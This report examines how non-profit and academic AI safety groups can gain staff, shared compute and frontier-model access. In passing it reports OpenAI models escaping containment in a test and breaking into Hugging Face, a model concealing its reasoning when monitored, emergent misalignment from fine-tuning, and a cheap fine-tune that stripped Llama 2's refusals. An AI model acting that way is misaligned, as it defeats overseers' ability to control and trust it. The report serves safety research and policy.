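# How non-profit and academic AI safety groups can build the capacity to keep pace with frontier AI development

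## Who the safety groups are and what they lack

AI safety research aims to prevent AI from causing serious harm through misuse, accidents, or systems that act against their operators' wishes. It focuses mostly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build nearly all of these models and have their own safety staff. The safety groups in this report are the non-profit and academic teams that also research, test and review AI systems to reduce serious harm. They have far fewer people, chips and dollars than the companies whose models they study.

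Demand for their work rose suddenly in the autumn of 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI systems behaved in ways their developers had not expected. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that executives of six companies signed a White House document in late September that includes a voluntary pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The companies turned to a few small organizations that hardly anyone outside the field had heard of two months earlier. When CNBC (2026) reported on these evaluators in October, Kevin Werbach, who directs an AI accountability lab at the University of Pennsylvania, called the ecosystem "not robust enough right now".

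### Types of group

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is probably the best known of the non-profit evaluators. It studies AI agents, which carry out long computer tasks on their own, and asks whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Beth Barnes founded it in 2022 after three years at OpenAI, partly because she thought a neutral third party should be developing safety tests, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. It began inside another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in December 2023. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) divides its work into assessing risk across the industry, measuring AI capabilities, and studying how well automated monitors catch AI systems that misbehave. Donors fund nearly all of this work. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it uses a great deal of free model access from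 them.

Apollo Research focuses on a narrower worry, that a model might covertly work against its developer's intentions. Transluce builds tools for examining how AI systems behave, and its head of governance, Conrad Stosz, also chairs an industry group, the AI Evaluator Forum. Some businesses do overlapping work for profit, including Vals AI, a startup that builds tests of how models perform on industry-specific tasks, and the consulting firm Accenture. They fall outside the definition of a safety group but belong to the same small market.

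University labs have worked on AI safety longer than most of the evaluators. Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at UC Berkeley in 2016, when most academics regarded the subject as fringe, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* recounts. Academics have more freedom than company researchers to choose their questions and publish the answers. But they have much less compute, and the average doctoral stipend in computer science is roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. The field also has training programs such as MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which matches early-career researchers with mentors. MATS produces research, but it contributes to the field mainly by training people.

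Government institutes do some of the same work. The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models much as METR does, but it is part of a government department, so it spends public money and answers to ministers. METR lists the institute as both a partner and a funder, and also advises the European Union's AI Office under a small paid contract. Some government spending on understanding AI therefore reaches the non-profits, which provide some of what governments know about testing.

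### Four kinds of work

People who talk about the "capacity" of these groups can mean any of four activities, which use different resources.

Some safety experiments require training models, for instance to find out whether a certain way of rewarding a model teaches it to deceive. Training takes compute, the processing power needed to train or run AI models, usually on specialized chips (GPUs). Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though it labels the estimate speculative. One of Nvidia's H100 GPUs manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in practice, so a safety group with 1,000 of them would need about 40 years to complete the same run.

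So safety groups train small models or start from a finished one. Anyone who has a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, can run it, inspect it and alter it by fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of data. The leading American companies keep the weights of their best models to themselves, so outside researchers mostly have to experiment on models whose developers publish the weights. These open-weight models seem to lag by about half a year. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that scale, GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model from June 2026, scored slightly below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025, though the margins of error on both scores are wide.

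Training people is a separate activity that requires mentors' time above all. Its benefits also come late, because someone who enters a doctoral program now will finish several generations of models later.

Safety groups also run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Researchers typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyze its responses. The simplest evaluations need only an API, a service through which outsiders send requests to a model without holding its weights. Interpreting a score can take more work than getting it, because testers need to know how people do on the same tasks. To establish this human baseline, they pay skilled people to attempt the tasks and record how long they take and how often they succeed. METR's best-known result depends on such baselines. In 2025 it reported that the length of the tasks AI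 agents could complete, measured by the time people need for them, had doubled about every seven months over six years. Business Standard notes that forecasters have relied heavily on that trend.

Independent review, an outside body's examination of a company's models, risk assessment or safety practices, goes further than testing. The reviewer starts from something the company claims and asks whether the evidence supports it. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research of November 2026 is a good illustration, and the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces its terms. Apollo is to assess four claims:

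- that training gave OpenAI's models no incentive to subvert their developer's intentions;
- that strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior) do not bring out subversion;
- that the models have not attempted it during internal use;
- that the reasoning behind any such attempt would be detectable.

An outsider with only API access could test the second of these, and only in part. Testing the rest requires training data, internal logs and conversations with OpenAI's researchers.

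### The size of the gap

METR had 20 employees in March 2024. Business Standard, relaying an interview that Barnes gave to Business Insider before METR announced new funding in August 2026, put the number at around 35 at the time of the interview. In October, CNBC found fewer than 50 full-time staff on METR's website. Even with 49 employees, METR would have grown by roughly 40 percent a year, which is fast for a research organization. But the companies it studies employ thousands of people, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the amount of new AI computing capacity coming online each quarter has been rising about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

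Nobody keeps a census of the whole field. The most complete public count is from 2025 and comes to about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with some 600 in technical research at about 70 organizations and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. Technical staff had been growing by about 21 percent a year. These numbers are accurate to little better than an order of magnitude. The compiler guessed each organization's staff intuitively after looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. One organization appeared twice in the data, and at least one reader thought that dozens were missing. The total excludes company employees who work on safety only some of the time, but includes the dedicated safety teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The non-profit and academic part of the field is therefore smaller than 1,100, though nobody has worked out by how much.

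A newer count, from March 2026, covers only the companies. A Bloomberg columnist asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI how many people they had working on safety. None gave a number, so the columnist turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm that searched LinkedIn, company websites and news articles. It identified 373 people working full time on safety among more than 11,000 employees, or a little over 3 percent, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to*, which republished the column. xAI did not reply to the estimates, and the other companies called them too low but did not offer better ones. The search may have missed people whose public profiles give little detail about their work, but it also counted fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties. The figure is also dated, since OpenAI's *Research acceleration*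 (2026) reports that the working time the company's researchers devote to safety and alignment rose 77 percent between January and September 2026. Still, 373 people is more than seven times METR's staff, so the outside evaluators are small even compared with the companies' own safety teams.

The funding gap affects daily work as well as data centers. In October 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. At the median rate, each researcher would use $600,000 worth over a year of 250 working days. A group of 50 would spend $30 million, more than twice what METR received in contributions in 2024, although its fundraising has since grown several-fold. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price to run its own models, but an outside group pays list price unless a company gives it free use,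 as several do for METR.

Safety groups are also short of time. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Between February 2024 and the middle of 2026, the lead changed 17 times and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. If a group takes three months to evaluate the leading model, that model will usually have lost the lead by the time the group finishes. The pace has not slowed since. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set another record on the index by November 11, and later that month thezvi mentioned in *AI #196* two new OpenAI models and one from Google that the blog had yet to cover in full.

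### Why the scarcest input sets the output

It would be natural to treat these shortages as one large shortage and to suppose that any help closes part of it. That is often wrong. A team with 1,000 GPUs and no access to a new model cannot test it. A team that has access, but nobody free to analyze the results, cannot say what the test found. Economists describe this kind of production with a minimum:

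*evaluations completed = min(staff available ÷ staff needed per evaluation, compute available ÷ compute needed per evaluation, models the group can reach)*

A hypothetical group has enough staff for six evaluations a year, enough compute for twenty, and early access to two models. It completes two evaluations, one for each model. Doubling its compute or hiring more staff would not change that. If companies instead gave it early access to eight more models, it would complete six evaluations, the most its staff can handle.

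Safety groups seem to lack different things. Universities have plenty of eager students but lack chips and access to closed models. METR's chief executive says it has recently had more trouble finding researchers than money. One of METR's constraints suddenly eased in October 2026, when Anthropic gave six of its researchers laptops, office space and access close to an employee's, making them embedded evaluators. They may publish their assessments without Anthropic's approval, apart from narrow categories of confidential material, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

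With that much access, the likely limit is reading time. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He argued that a team that must read risk reviews, training records and incident reports while designing its own tests will spend most of its effort keeping up, and will leave some things unread. Krell draws on his experience of security audits and offers no measurements of METR's work. His objection still seems right, though limited, and more chips would not address it.

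The formula is too strict in one respect, because some inputs can partly replace others. Money can buy compute, and AI agents can do part of the analysis. Access has the fewest substitutes because only the developer can grant it.

Sound methods are also hard to replace, and the companies are not obviously better off here than the outsiders. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on loss of control, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure results are informative about a model outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said that each step from a single model to a larger system to several interacting agents adds new sources of variance. The problem may be getting worse. METR's researchers describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of their November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving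 rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Eleven people, more than a fifth of METR's staff, contributed to that update.

### What "keeping pace" can mean

Whether safety groups can keep pace depends on what they are trying to match, and they cannot match the industry's spending. According to Transformer, training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 GPUs and hundreds of millions of dollars in compute. A non-profit whose staff grows by 40 percent a year falls further behind an industry that adds more than twice as much computing capacity each year as the year before.

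Testing every major release is more feasible, because running a finished model costs far less than training it, but there are many releases to test. In April 2026 alone, at least nine developers released models that appear in Epoch AI's data, though not all of these were at the frontier. Testing only the models that take the lead on the index would mean seven or eight a year, which several groups might manage if they divided the work. Publications that try to cover everything have already had to adjust. The International AI Safety Report, backed by 30 countries, started as an annual review. Nine months after the first edition, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) conceded in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that one report a year was too slow, and began issuing updates in between.

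The third possibility is to answer the few questions on which decisions depend. Could this model help an attacker break into a company's network who could not do so otherwise? Would the developer's monitoring detect a model that was working against the developer? A developer needs these answers before it releases a model or uses it for internal work, and a legislator needs them before writing a rule. Many of the questions also apply to later models, so a good method for answering one can be reused seven weeks later.

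Outside scrutiny of AI companies can be cheap. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped containment during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor to provide an outside account of what had happened, and METR took no payment for it, CNBC reports. Three people could do this because OpenAI had already paid for the training and the test, and had the records. They needed access to the evidence and the skill to interpret it. Anthropic compares its own arrangement with METR to bank supervision, where regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. Like those inspectors, safety groups doing this work don't need as much capital as the companies they examine.

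The argument has limits. Some important questions are about training itself, such as whether a method that looks safe in a small model stays safe in one a thousand times larger, and a group that can afford only small models may be unable to answer them. A group that reviews only a few questions also has to pick the right ones. Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to look into four claims, and they could easily miss a danger that none of the claims covers. Apollo says its reports will list the questions it was unable to assess.

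## Shared compute pools

Safety groups that can't afford enough chips for an experiment can use a compute pool, a stock of chips or cloud credits that many research teams share. A funder buys or borrows the hardware, a small staff runs it, and teams apply for time on it. Several governments run pools for research in general, and at least one non-profit runs one only for AI safety.

### What researchers have without a pool

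The commonly quoted figures on academic compute come from a small survey. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun et al., 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024 about the hardware they could use for a single project. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85 percent had no budget for renting chips in the cloud. One reported waiting up to two or three days to use the university's cluster. At 41 percent of respondents' institutions, users could not run one job across several machines, which limits the size of model they can train.

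The researchers recruited respondents by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels, so the people with the most to complain about may have been the most likely to answer. Their answers varied widely. A Swiss respondent mentioned an initiative that would soon give the country's universities 10,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs to share, while a professor at an American liberal arts college had four desktop-grade GPUs in one computer. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), an earlier and larger survey, found a similar spread. Of 229 researchers, some of them in industry, 62 percent had fewer than eight GPUs, and 15 had access to 86 percent of all the GPUs reported.

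Newer data suggests a slow improvement. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) reports that, among natural language processing papers that disclose their GPU counts, the share using only one or two fell from 49.5 percent in 2020 to 35.9 percent in 2025. But only 11.7 percent reported nine or more in 2025, and papers with industry authors reported more capacity than the rest. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) reports that Australian universities own an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users.

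It's less clear that more GPUs would make academic research better. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang et al., 2025) examined 5,889 papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses, from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. It also surveyed 229 first authors. The median paper used four GPUs. The number of GPUs correlated only modestly with citations, though total processing power correlated more strongly. At the one conference that publishes its rejections, accepted and rejected papers used very similar amounts of compute. These measurements are rough because the team used a language model to extract GPU counts from the papers, and it recovered the number for only 116 of the 288 sampled papers whose authors could supply it.

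A more basic problem with the study is that Hao and colleagues could observe only the experiments that people ran, not the ones they gave up on, and a researcher who has four GPUs will choose a project that four GPUs can handle. Khandelwal and colleagues describe the harm that missing experiments can do. After the image model CLIP came out in 2021, researchers credited its gains to one feature of its training. About three years passed before better-controlled experiments showed that this feature had received too much of the credit. A safety group that wants to know whether a training method makes models deceptive needs the same kind of controlled comparison, and probably can't wait three years for it.

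### How a pool works

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, runs a cluster of 256 Nvidia A100 GPUs that safety researchers can use for free. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that a machine with eight A100s cost just under $200,000 in 2024, so the machines for a cluster this size would have cost about $6.4 million. Renting the same machines from Amazon for five years would have cost about $21 million. An owner also pays for electricity, networking and staff, but owning is still likely to be cheaper for a pool that keeps its chips in use.

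Staff at the Center for AI Safety must approve each project before it starts. They accept only machine learning safety research and exclude work that makes models more capable in general, even when this would improve safety. The lead researcher can add up to four collaborators and gets access for one or two four-month periods. Each period ends shortly after a major conference deadline, and researchers must then report their progress to keep their access. Approved projects have no quota of GPU hours.

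Users submit jobs to SLURM, a scheduling program that ranks them in a queue. It gives lower priority to jobs that need many GPUs and stops any job after 48 hours unless staff have approved more time. Staff can also move a job up the queue. Before conference deadlines, demand can be so high that nobody can reserve GPUs in advance. These rules suit a field in which most teams run many short experiments, but they discourage the large runs that a team can't do on its own hardware.

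Engineering support can be worth as much as the chips. Khandelwal and colleagues timed the training of Pythia-1B, a small language model, on four A100s. Training would take 41 days with default settings and 18 with the best combination of standard efficiency techniques. Across the Pythia models they tested, the tuned settings were on average 4.3 times as fast. For a newcomer training Pythia-1B, getting those settings from a support engineer would be like having more than twice the hardware. For maintenance, *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a workshop report for the US National Science Foundation, recommends having experienced staff available to handle hardware failures and software upgrades.

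Replacing old chips is harder to arrange, because a funder may pay for a machine once and then only for running it. Four A100s, a chip from 2020, can train Pythia-1B in 18 days, while four H100s, from the next generation, can do it in 8. The industry's quarterly additions of computing capacity grow about 2.5-fold a year. If its total capacity grows at the same rate, a pool that buys no new chips will have 40 percent of its original share of that capacity after one year and 16 percent after two.

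### Which pools safety groups can use

By the autumn of 2025, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) was accepting outside applications to its cluster only from researchers who had AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. The public form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, was closed, and according to a note on it, limited capacity had restricted the program mainly to professors. People in training programs could get access to a few machines. Everyone else had to turn to public pools, where safety projects compete with biology and physics projects.

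The largest American effort is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The US National Science Foundation launched it as a pilot in January 2024, with partners including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. Government Executive (2026) reports that it was originally due to expire in January 2026. It has since become permanent, at least formally. In September 2026 the foundation awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations center for NAIRR with a sister institution in Texas. Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that the pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years.

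The award covers operations, management and coordination but not the purchase of infrastructure such as chips, according to Grantexec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. NAIRR therefore still depends for hardware on other federal programs and on its partners, including more than 25 in the private sector by the NSF's count. The selection process was also slow. The NSF published its call for proposals in September 2025, according to its *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), and announced the winner a year later.

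Britain's AI Research Resource has two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Zenith in Cambridge. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* lists Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Dell and HPE among the resource's partners. The table compares these two public pools with the Center for AI Safety's cluster.

| Pool | What a project can get | Who may apply | Waiting time | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety cluster | A share of 256 A100s, with no fixed limit on hours | Mainly professors working on AI safety | Depends on the queue; longest before conference deadlines | Almost closed to newcomers in late 2025 |
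| NAIRR (US) | Compute or cloud credits for 12 months | US researchers and educators, and reportedly non-profits | One to three months for a decision in 2024 | Moving from pilot to permanent service |
| AI Research Resource (UK) | 10,000 to 1.4 million GPU hours over 3 to 12 months | UK-based researchers from academia, industry and other organizations | About four and a half to five and a half weeks from closing date to first start dates on the larger routes | Smallest route open all year; largest closed in July 2026 |

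The British allocations are easier to judge as a number of GPUs running around the clock. The smallest route offers up to 10,000 GPU hours over three months, according to *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, a page from the national research funder, UKRI. That comes to fewer than five GPUs, about what a typical academic already has. The largest route went up to 1.4 million hours, or 160 GPUs running for a year, which is more than half as many as the Center for AI Safety shares among all its users. But UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* lists scientific priorities for that route, including materials science, nuclear fusion, medical research, engineering biology and quantum technologies. AI safety is not on the list, though a safety team might try to fit under the last item, "AI-driven research and scientific discovery". A middle route of 50,000 to 150,000 hours closed in January 2026,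 according to UKRI.

Neither public pool reserves capacity for safety research as the Center for AI Safety does. NAIRR comes closest, since its goals include advancing AI interpretability, security and trust, but these goals do not guarantee compute to any safety group. Both pools seem to be open to non-profits outside universities. Granted AI, an unofficial grant-listing site, includes non-profits among NAIRR's eligible applicants. The British resource admits "other organisations", but the UK government requires projects to take place in the UK and aim for benefits there, so an American group such as METR would have to do the work in Britain.

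Being eligible for a shared compute pool doesn't guarantee much access to it. From 2014 to 2023, about 71 percent of the people using the National Science Foundation's shared computing resources worked at R1 universities, the top research category in the United States, and they used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. In *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, Allen and Taufer (2026) link such gaps to the work of applying, because smaller institutions have no staff to prepare proposals and handle the paperwork. A safety group with a dozen employees has the same problem.

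The wait for approval also makes shared pools better suited to developing methods than to testing the newest release. In 2024, the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* listed a wait of one to three months for a decision. The typical leading model keeps its lead for about seven weeks, so it may well have been overtaken before an approved project starts.

A federation avoids some of these problems by leaving the machines with their owners. The National Research Platform links computers at many institutions and lets researchers and teachers use them through a web browser. According to NJEdge (2026), it also handles system management and cybersecurity for smaller institutions. This most helps colleges that can buy a machine but can't hire someone to run it. Each owner presumably still pays to replace its own old chips, so no single grant has to cover the cost, but owners aren't obliged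 to replace them.

In Europe, the EuroHPC program buys supercomputers jointly with member states and awards time on them. In California, a state law of September 2025 set up a consortium to design CalCompute, a planned public cluster, with a report due by January 2027. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the American and European programs as proof that governments can provide compute on a large scale, but points out that the users do not govern them. Users therefore have little say when priorities change. But a government can make an exception. France gave subsidized time on its Jean Zay supercomputer to BigScience, a loose collaboration of more than 1,000 contributors, which used it to build BLOOM, an open language model (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, 2025).

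### What a pool can train

A rough calculation shows which experiments are within reach. An A100 can in theory perform 312 trillion operations per second. Suppose that training jobs achieve 40 percent of that and that the Center for AI Safety's 256 GPUs never stand idle:

*256 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 3.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, or about 10²⁴ FLOP per year*

At that rate, a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, would take about 500 years. The 40 percent assumption is also optimistic for beginners. Khandelwal and colleagues found that untuned training runs took about six times as long as calculated from the chips' theoretical speed.

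Fine-tuning takes far less compute. Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter (a single weight) for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on 1 billion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which the whole cluster could do in under four hours. A team could test 20 variations of a training method in about nine days, running each three times to check whether the results were due to chance.

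A researcher with four A100s couldn't do even one of those runs, because the model wouldn't fit in memory. Standard fine-tuning takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,120 gigabytes for this model, and four A100s have at most 320 gigabytes. Even if the model fit, one run would take ten days. Some methods change only a small fraction of the weights and need much less memory, but a team that wants to study ordinary training has to use many GPUs at once.

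Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training rewards the good ones, takes more compute because the model also has to write the text it learns from. If the same model writes 10 billion tokens and then trains on them, the total is about 5.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. That would occupy all 256 GPUs for 49 hours, an hour over the cluster's limit for a single job. The actual run would take longer because generating text usually uses chips less efficiently than training does. Experiments on whether rewards teach a model to deceive often use reinforcement learning. A pool can support them, but not for many teams at a time.

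Training small models from scratch is also feasible. With tuned settings, Pythia-1B takes 72 GPU-days, so the cluster could train about 1,300 such models in a year. The 6.9-billion-parameter version takes 616 GPU-days, so the cluster could train about 150 of those. Researchers could use such runs to find out how training data affects a model's later behavior. They still could not tell whether the results hold at frontier scale. To study a closed model, they would need access or API credits from its developer.

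Much safety research has never needed a large pool. *ThinkSafe* (2026), which tests a way to make reasoning models safer by training them on data they generate themselves, used two H100s. With support from the Center for AI Safety, researchers found automated ways to get past the safeguards of GPT-4 and other systems, and built a simple lie detector for language models. In another project the center supported, a team with a budget of a few hundred dollars fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 so that it refused fewer than 1 percent of harmful requests. According to the 2024 workshop report, few researchers would need hundreds of GPUs for weeks, and many would need four to eight at a time. Researchers who need only a few GPUs would benefit more from a pool with short queues than from a very large one.

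### Asking companies to contribute

AI companies have far more compute than any of these pools, so an obvious option is to ask them for some of it. The closest thing to an economic analysis of this option is *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University. It models how a single company should divide its chips among capability research, safety research and customers, starting from shares of 50, 5 and 45 percent.

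In the model, the company moves over 18 months from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. The risk of losing control of the AI has one part that accumulates with time and another that comes with each gain in capability. Safety research reduces both:

*risk at a given moment = (risk from time + risk from capability gains) × e^(−safety knowledge)*

Knowledge accumulates, so what the company learns early protects it for longer. The company can get extra compute for safety by cutting services to customers or by slowing capability research. Slower capability research gives safety researchers more time, but it postpones the benefits of better models and leaves the company exposed for longer at each level of capability.

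Gan finds that taking compute for safety from capability research causes a smaller loss than taking it from customers if customers could use less than 63.5 percent of the compute once that research is finished. Above that threshold, taking it from customers causes the smaller loss. If the compute comes from customers and they lose at most 11.5 percent of their services, safety's share could rise to 14.8 percent, which would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Spending more of the safety compute early would cut it to 51 percent. The 75 percent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is a judgment rather than a measurement. If the initial probability is 25 percent instead, the best early-spending plan cuts it to 14 percent.

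The answer also depends on how much of its compute the company already spends on research. If capability research uses more than 64 percent, the company should take some compute away from it, regardless of how much customers could use. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and some safety work, so capability research may or may not have exceeded 64 percent.

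Gan's model doesn't include outside groups, but it gives a rough idea of how much donating compute to them would delay a developer. Moving one percentage point of compute out of capability research delays the end of the 18 months by about 0.11 months, or three days. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. One percent of that is about $56 million, which at 2024 prices would buy the machines in the Center for AI Safety's cluster more than eight times over. A gift of that size would have little effect on the company but would give the safety groups more compute than most of them have ever had.

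The benefit is harder to estimate. Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. Raising that share from 5 to 6 percent would speed up learning by only about 5 percent, and outsiders who repeated the company's own work would add no more than that. If they instead studied questions the company neglects, and their work followed the same curve starting from zero, the gain would be about 22 percent. That figure is surely too high, because a square root rises implausibly fast near zero. Still, the case for outside compute is much stronger if outsiders choose different questions from the company's own staff.

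Gan's advice to spend early applies less well to outside groups. In the model, learning speeds up as soon as safety gets more compute, even if no one is hired. But a group of 50 people that receives thousands of GPUs will leave most of them idle until it can recruit.

Compute given to outside groups is easier to verify than compute promised for internal safety work, because the recipients can count the GPU hours they get. Anthropic's estimate that safety takes about 6 percent of its research compute relies on best-effort labels from a single week. OpenAI promised in 2023 to spend 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then on aligning superintelligent AI, but outsiders had no comparable way to check. The White House accord of September 2026 sets no amount of compute for safety research.

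A company that gives compute away may prefer projects that also improve its products. This preference matters in Gan's analysis of how well a fixed division of compute performs when nobody knows in advance how safety research works. The fixed division comes within 0.15 percentage points of the best informed choice if safety work doesn't advance capabilities, but can fall short by as much as 5.9 points if it does. A pool that takes company compute would therefore need a rule like the Center for AI Safety's ban on capability research, and staff who can apply it without the donor's approval.

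The easiest chips to ask for would be those Anthropic no longer needs. Anthropic has told investors that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply, so it probably has few to spare for now. But it has also warned that it may end up with leased or dedicated infrastructure that doesn't suit its needs. Lending such hardware would cost it little, and chips from 2020 can fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model in an afternoon.

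## Access to frontier models and company information

Outside researchers need access from the developer to study a closed model, however much computing power they have. The level of access determines which questions they can answer. A tester with a public API can check a benchmark score, but may need the developer's training records to find out why a model learned to cheat.

### What each level makes answerable

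The table lists kinds of access roughly from most to least common. Each question is hard or impossible to answer with only the access listed in the rows above it.

| Level of access | What it adds | A question it makes answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Public API | Answers from the released product | Does the developer's published benchmark score hold up? |
| API with fine-tuning | Further training on the group's own data | Does training in one bad habit change the model's behavior elsewhere? |
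| Version without refusal training | Answers to requests that the released model declines | How much could the model help an attacker if its refusals failed? |
| Visible reasoning | The full text a model writes while working toward an answer | Did the model's reasoning mention the rule it was about to break? |
| Weights | The model's internal calculations, which researchers can alter | Does an internal signal for "this is a test" cause the good behavior? |
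| Internal documents and usage data | Training records, logs and results from unreleased models | Is the company's progress speeding up, and is AI the reason? |

Groups don't have to gain these levels of access in order. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has the weights but none of the developer's internal documents, while a reviewer may read confidential documents without having access to the weights.

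Even the lowest level of access is useful. *Toward a public science of model behavior* points out that outsiders can use public benchmarks such as SWE-bench, a test of programming, to check what developers claim about their models. But a public API offers only the finished model, which has been trained to refuse some requests. When it declines one, the tester can't tell whether it lacks the ability or has learned to refuse. To find out, testers need a version without refusal training.

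Researchers can get surprising results by fine-tuning a model through an API, without access to its weights. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. When asked a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original model gave none. Prompting the original model would not have revealed this, because the fine-tuning caused the behavior.

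Seeing a model's reasoning helps researchers judge its motives. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a harmful action isn't enough to show that a model was knowingly working against its developer. Researchers who have investigated alarming behavior have mostly found benign explanations. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Such access may become less informative, though. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Senator Blumenthal (2026) cites the company's disclosure that GPT-6 Astra is "less monitorable" and showed signs of concealing its reasoning when it was aware of monitoring.

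Written reasoning can also leave out what led to the answer. Researchers who have a model's weights can look for a pattern of internal activity that appears when the model is being tested, suppress it, and see whether the behavior changes. They can also repeat the experiment years later, since nobody can withdraw their copy.

Internal data covers models that outsiders have never used. METR spent about 11 weeks analyzing Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff for a November 2026 report. It found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The analysis included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. METR could also rule out faster growth in training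 compute as the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Its evidence on productivity is weaker because it comes from informal polls and interviews, in which employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. People are poor judges of how long work would have taken them without help.

### Programs, credits and negotiated access

The easiest way to get free access is through a company's research program. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, under terms the company published in 2025, offered up to $1,000 in API credits to use within a year. Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program gave credits for work on safety and alignment and reviewed applications monthly. Google's Gemini Academic Program offered credits and higher usage limits only to applicants with an academic affiliation, which excluded independent non-profits.

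Credits on this scale suit a student's project, but $1,000 would last less than half a day at the rate OpenAI's median researcher uses AI agents. The programs also mostly pay for the same API that any customer can use, so they make access cheaper but rarely let researchers do more with the models.

Groups that want more access have to negotiate for it. METR's first arrangements were poor. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements. METR had no right to share its findings with outsiders, nobody formally expected those findings to affect a release, and its access was too limited for a proper evaluation.

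METR's position is much better now. OpenAI and Anthropic have given it access and compute credits, and it published summaries of its pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. It also reviews documents that the public sees only in part. METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted text of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work, so it could judge the redactions as well as the argument.

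This route depends on which companies volunteer. METR's list of updates from January to early November 2026 includes four reviews of company risk reports, all concerning Anthropic. Access also depends on reputation, which new groups lack. A developer that has already spent months setting up secure access for METR has little reason to do the same for a small, unknown team.

### Open-weight models as a substitute

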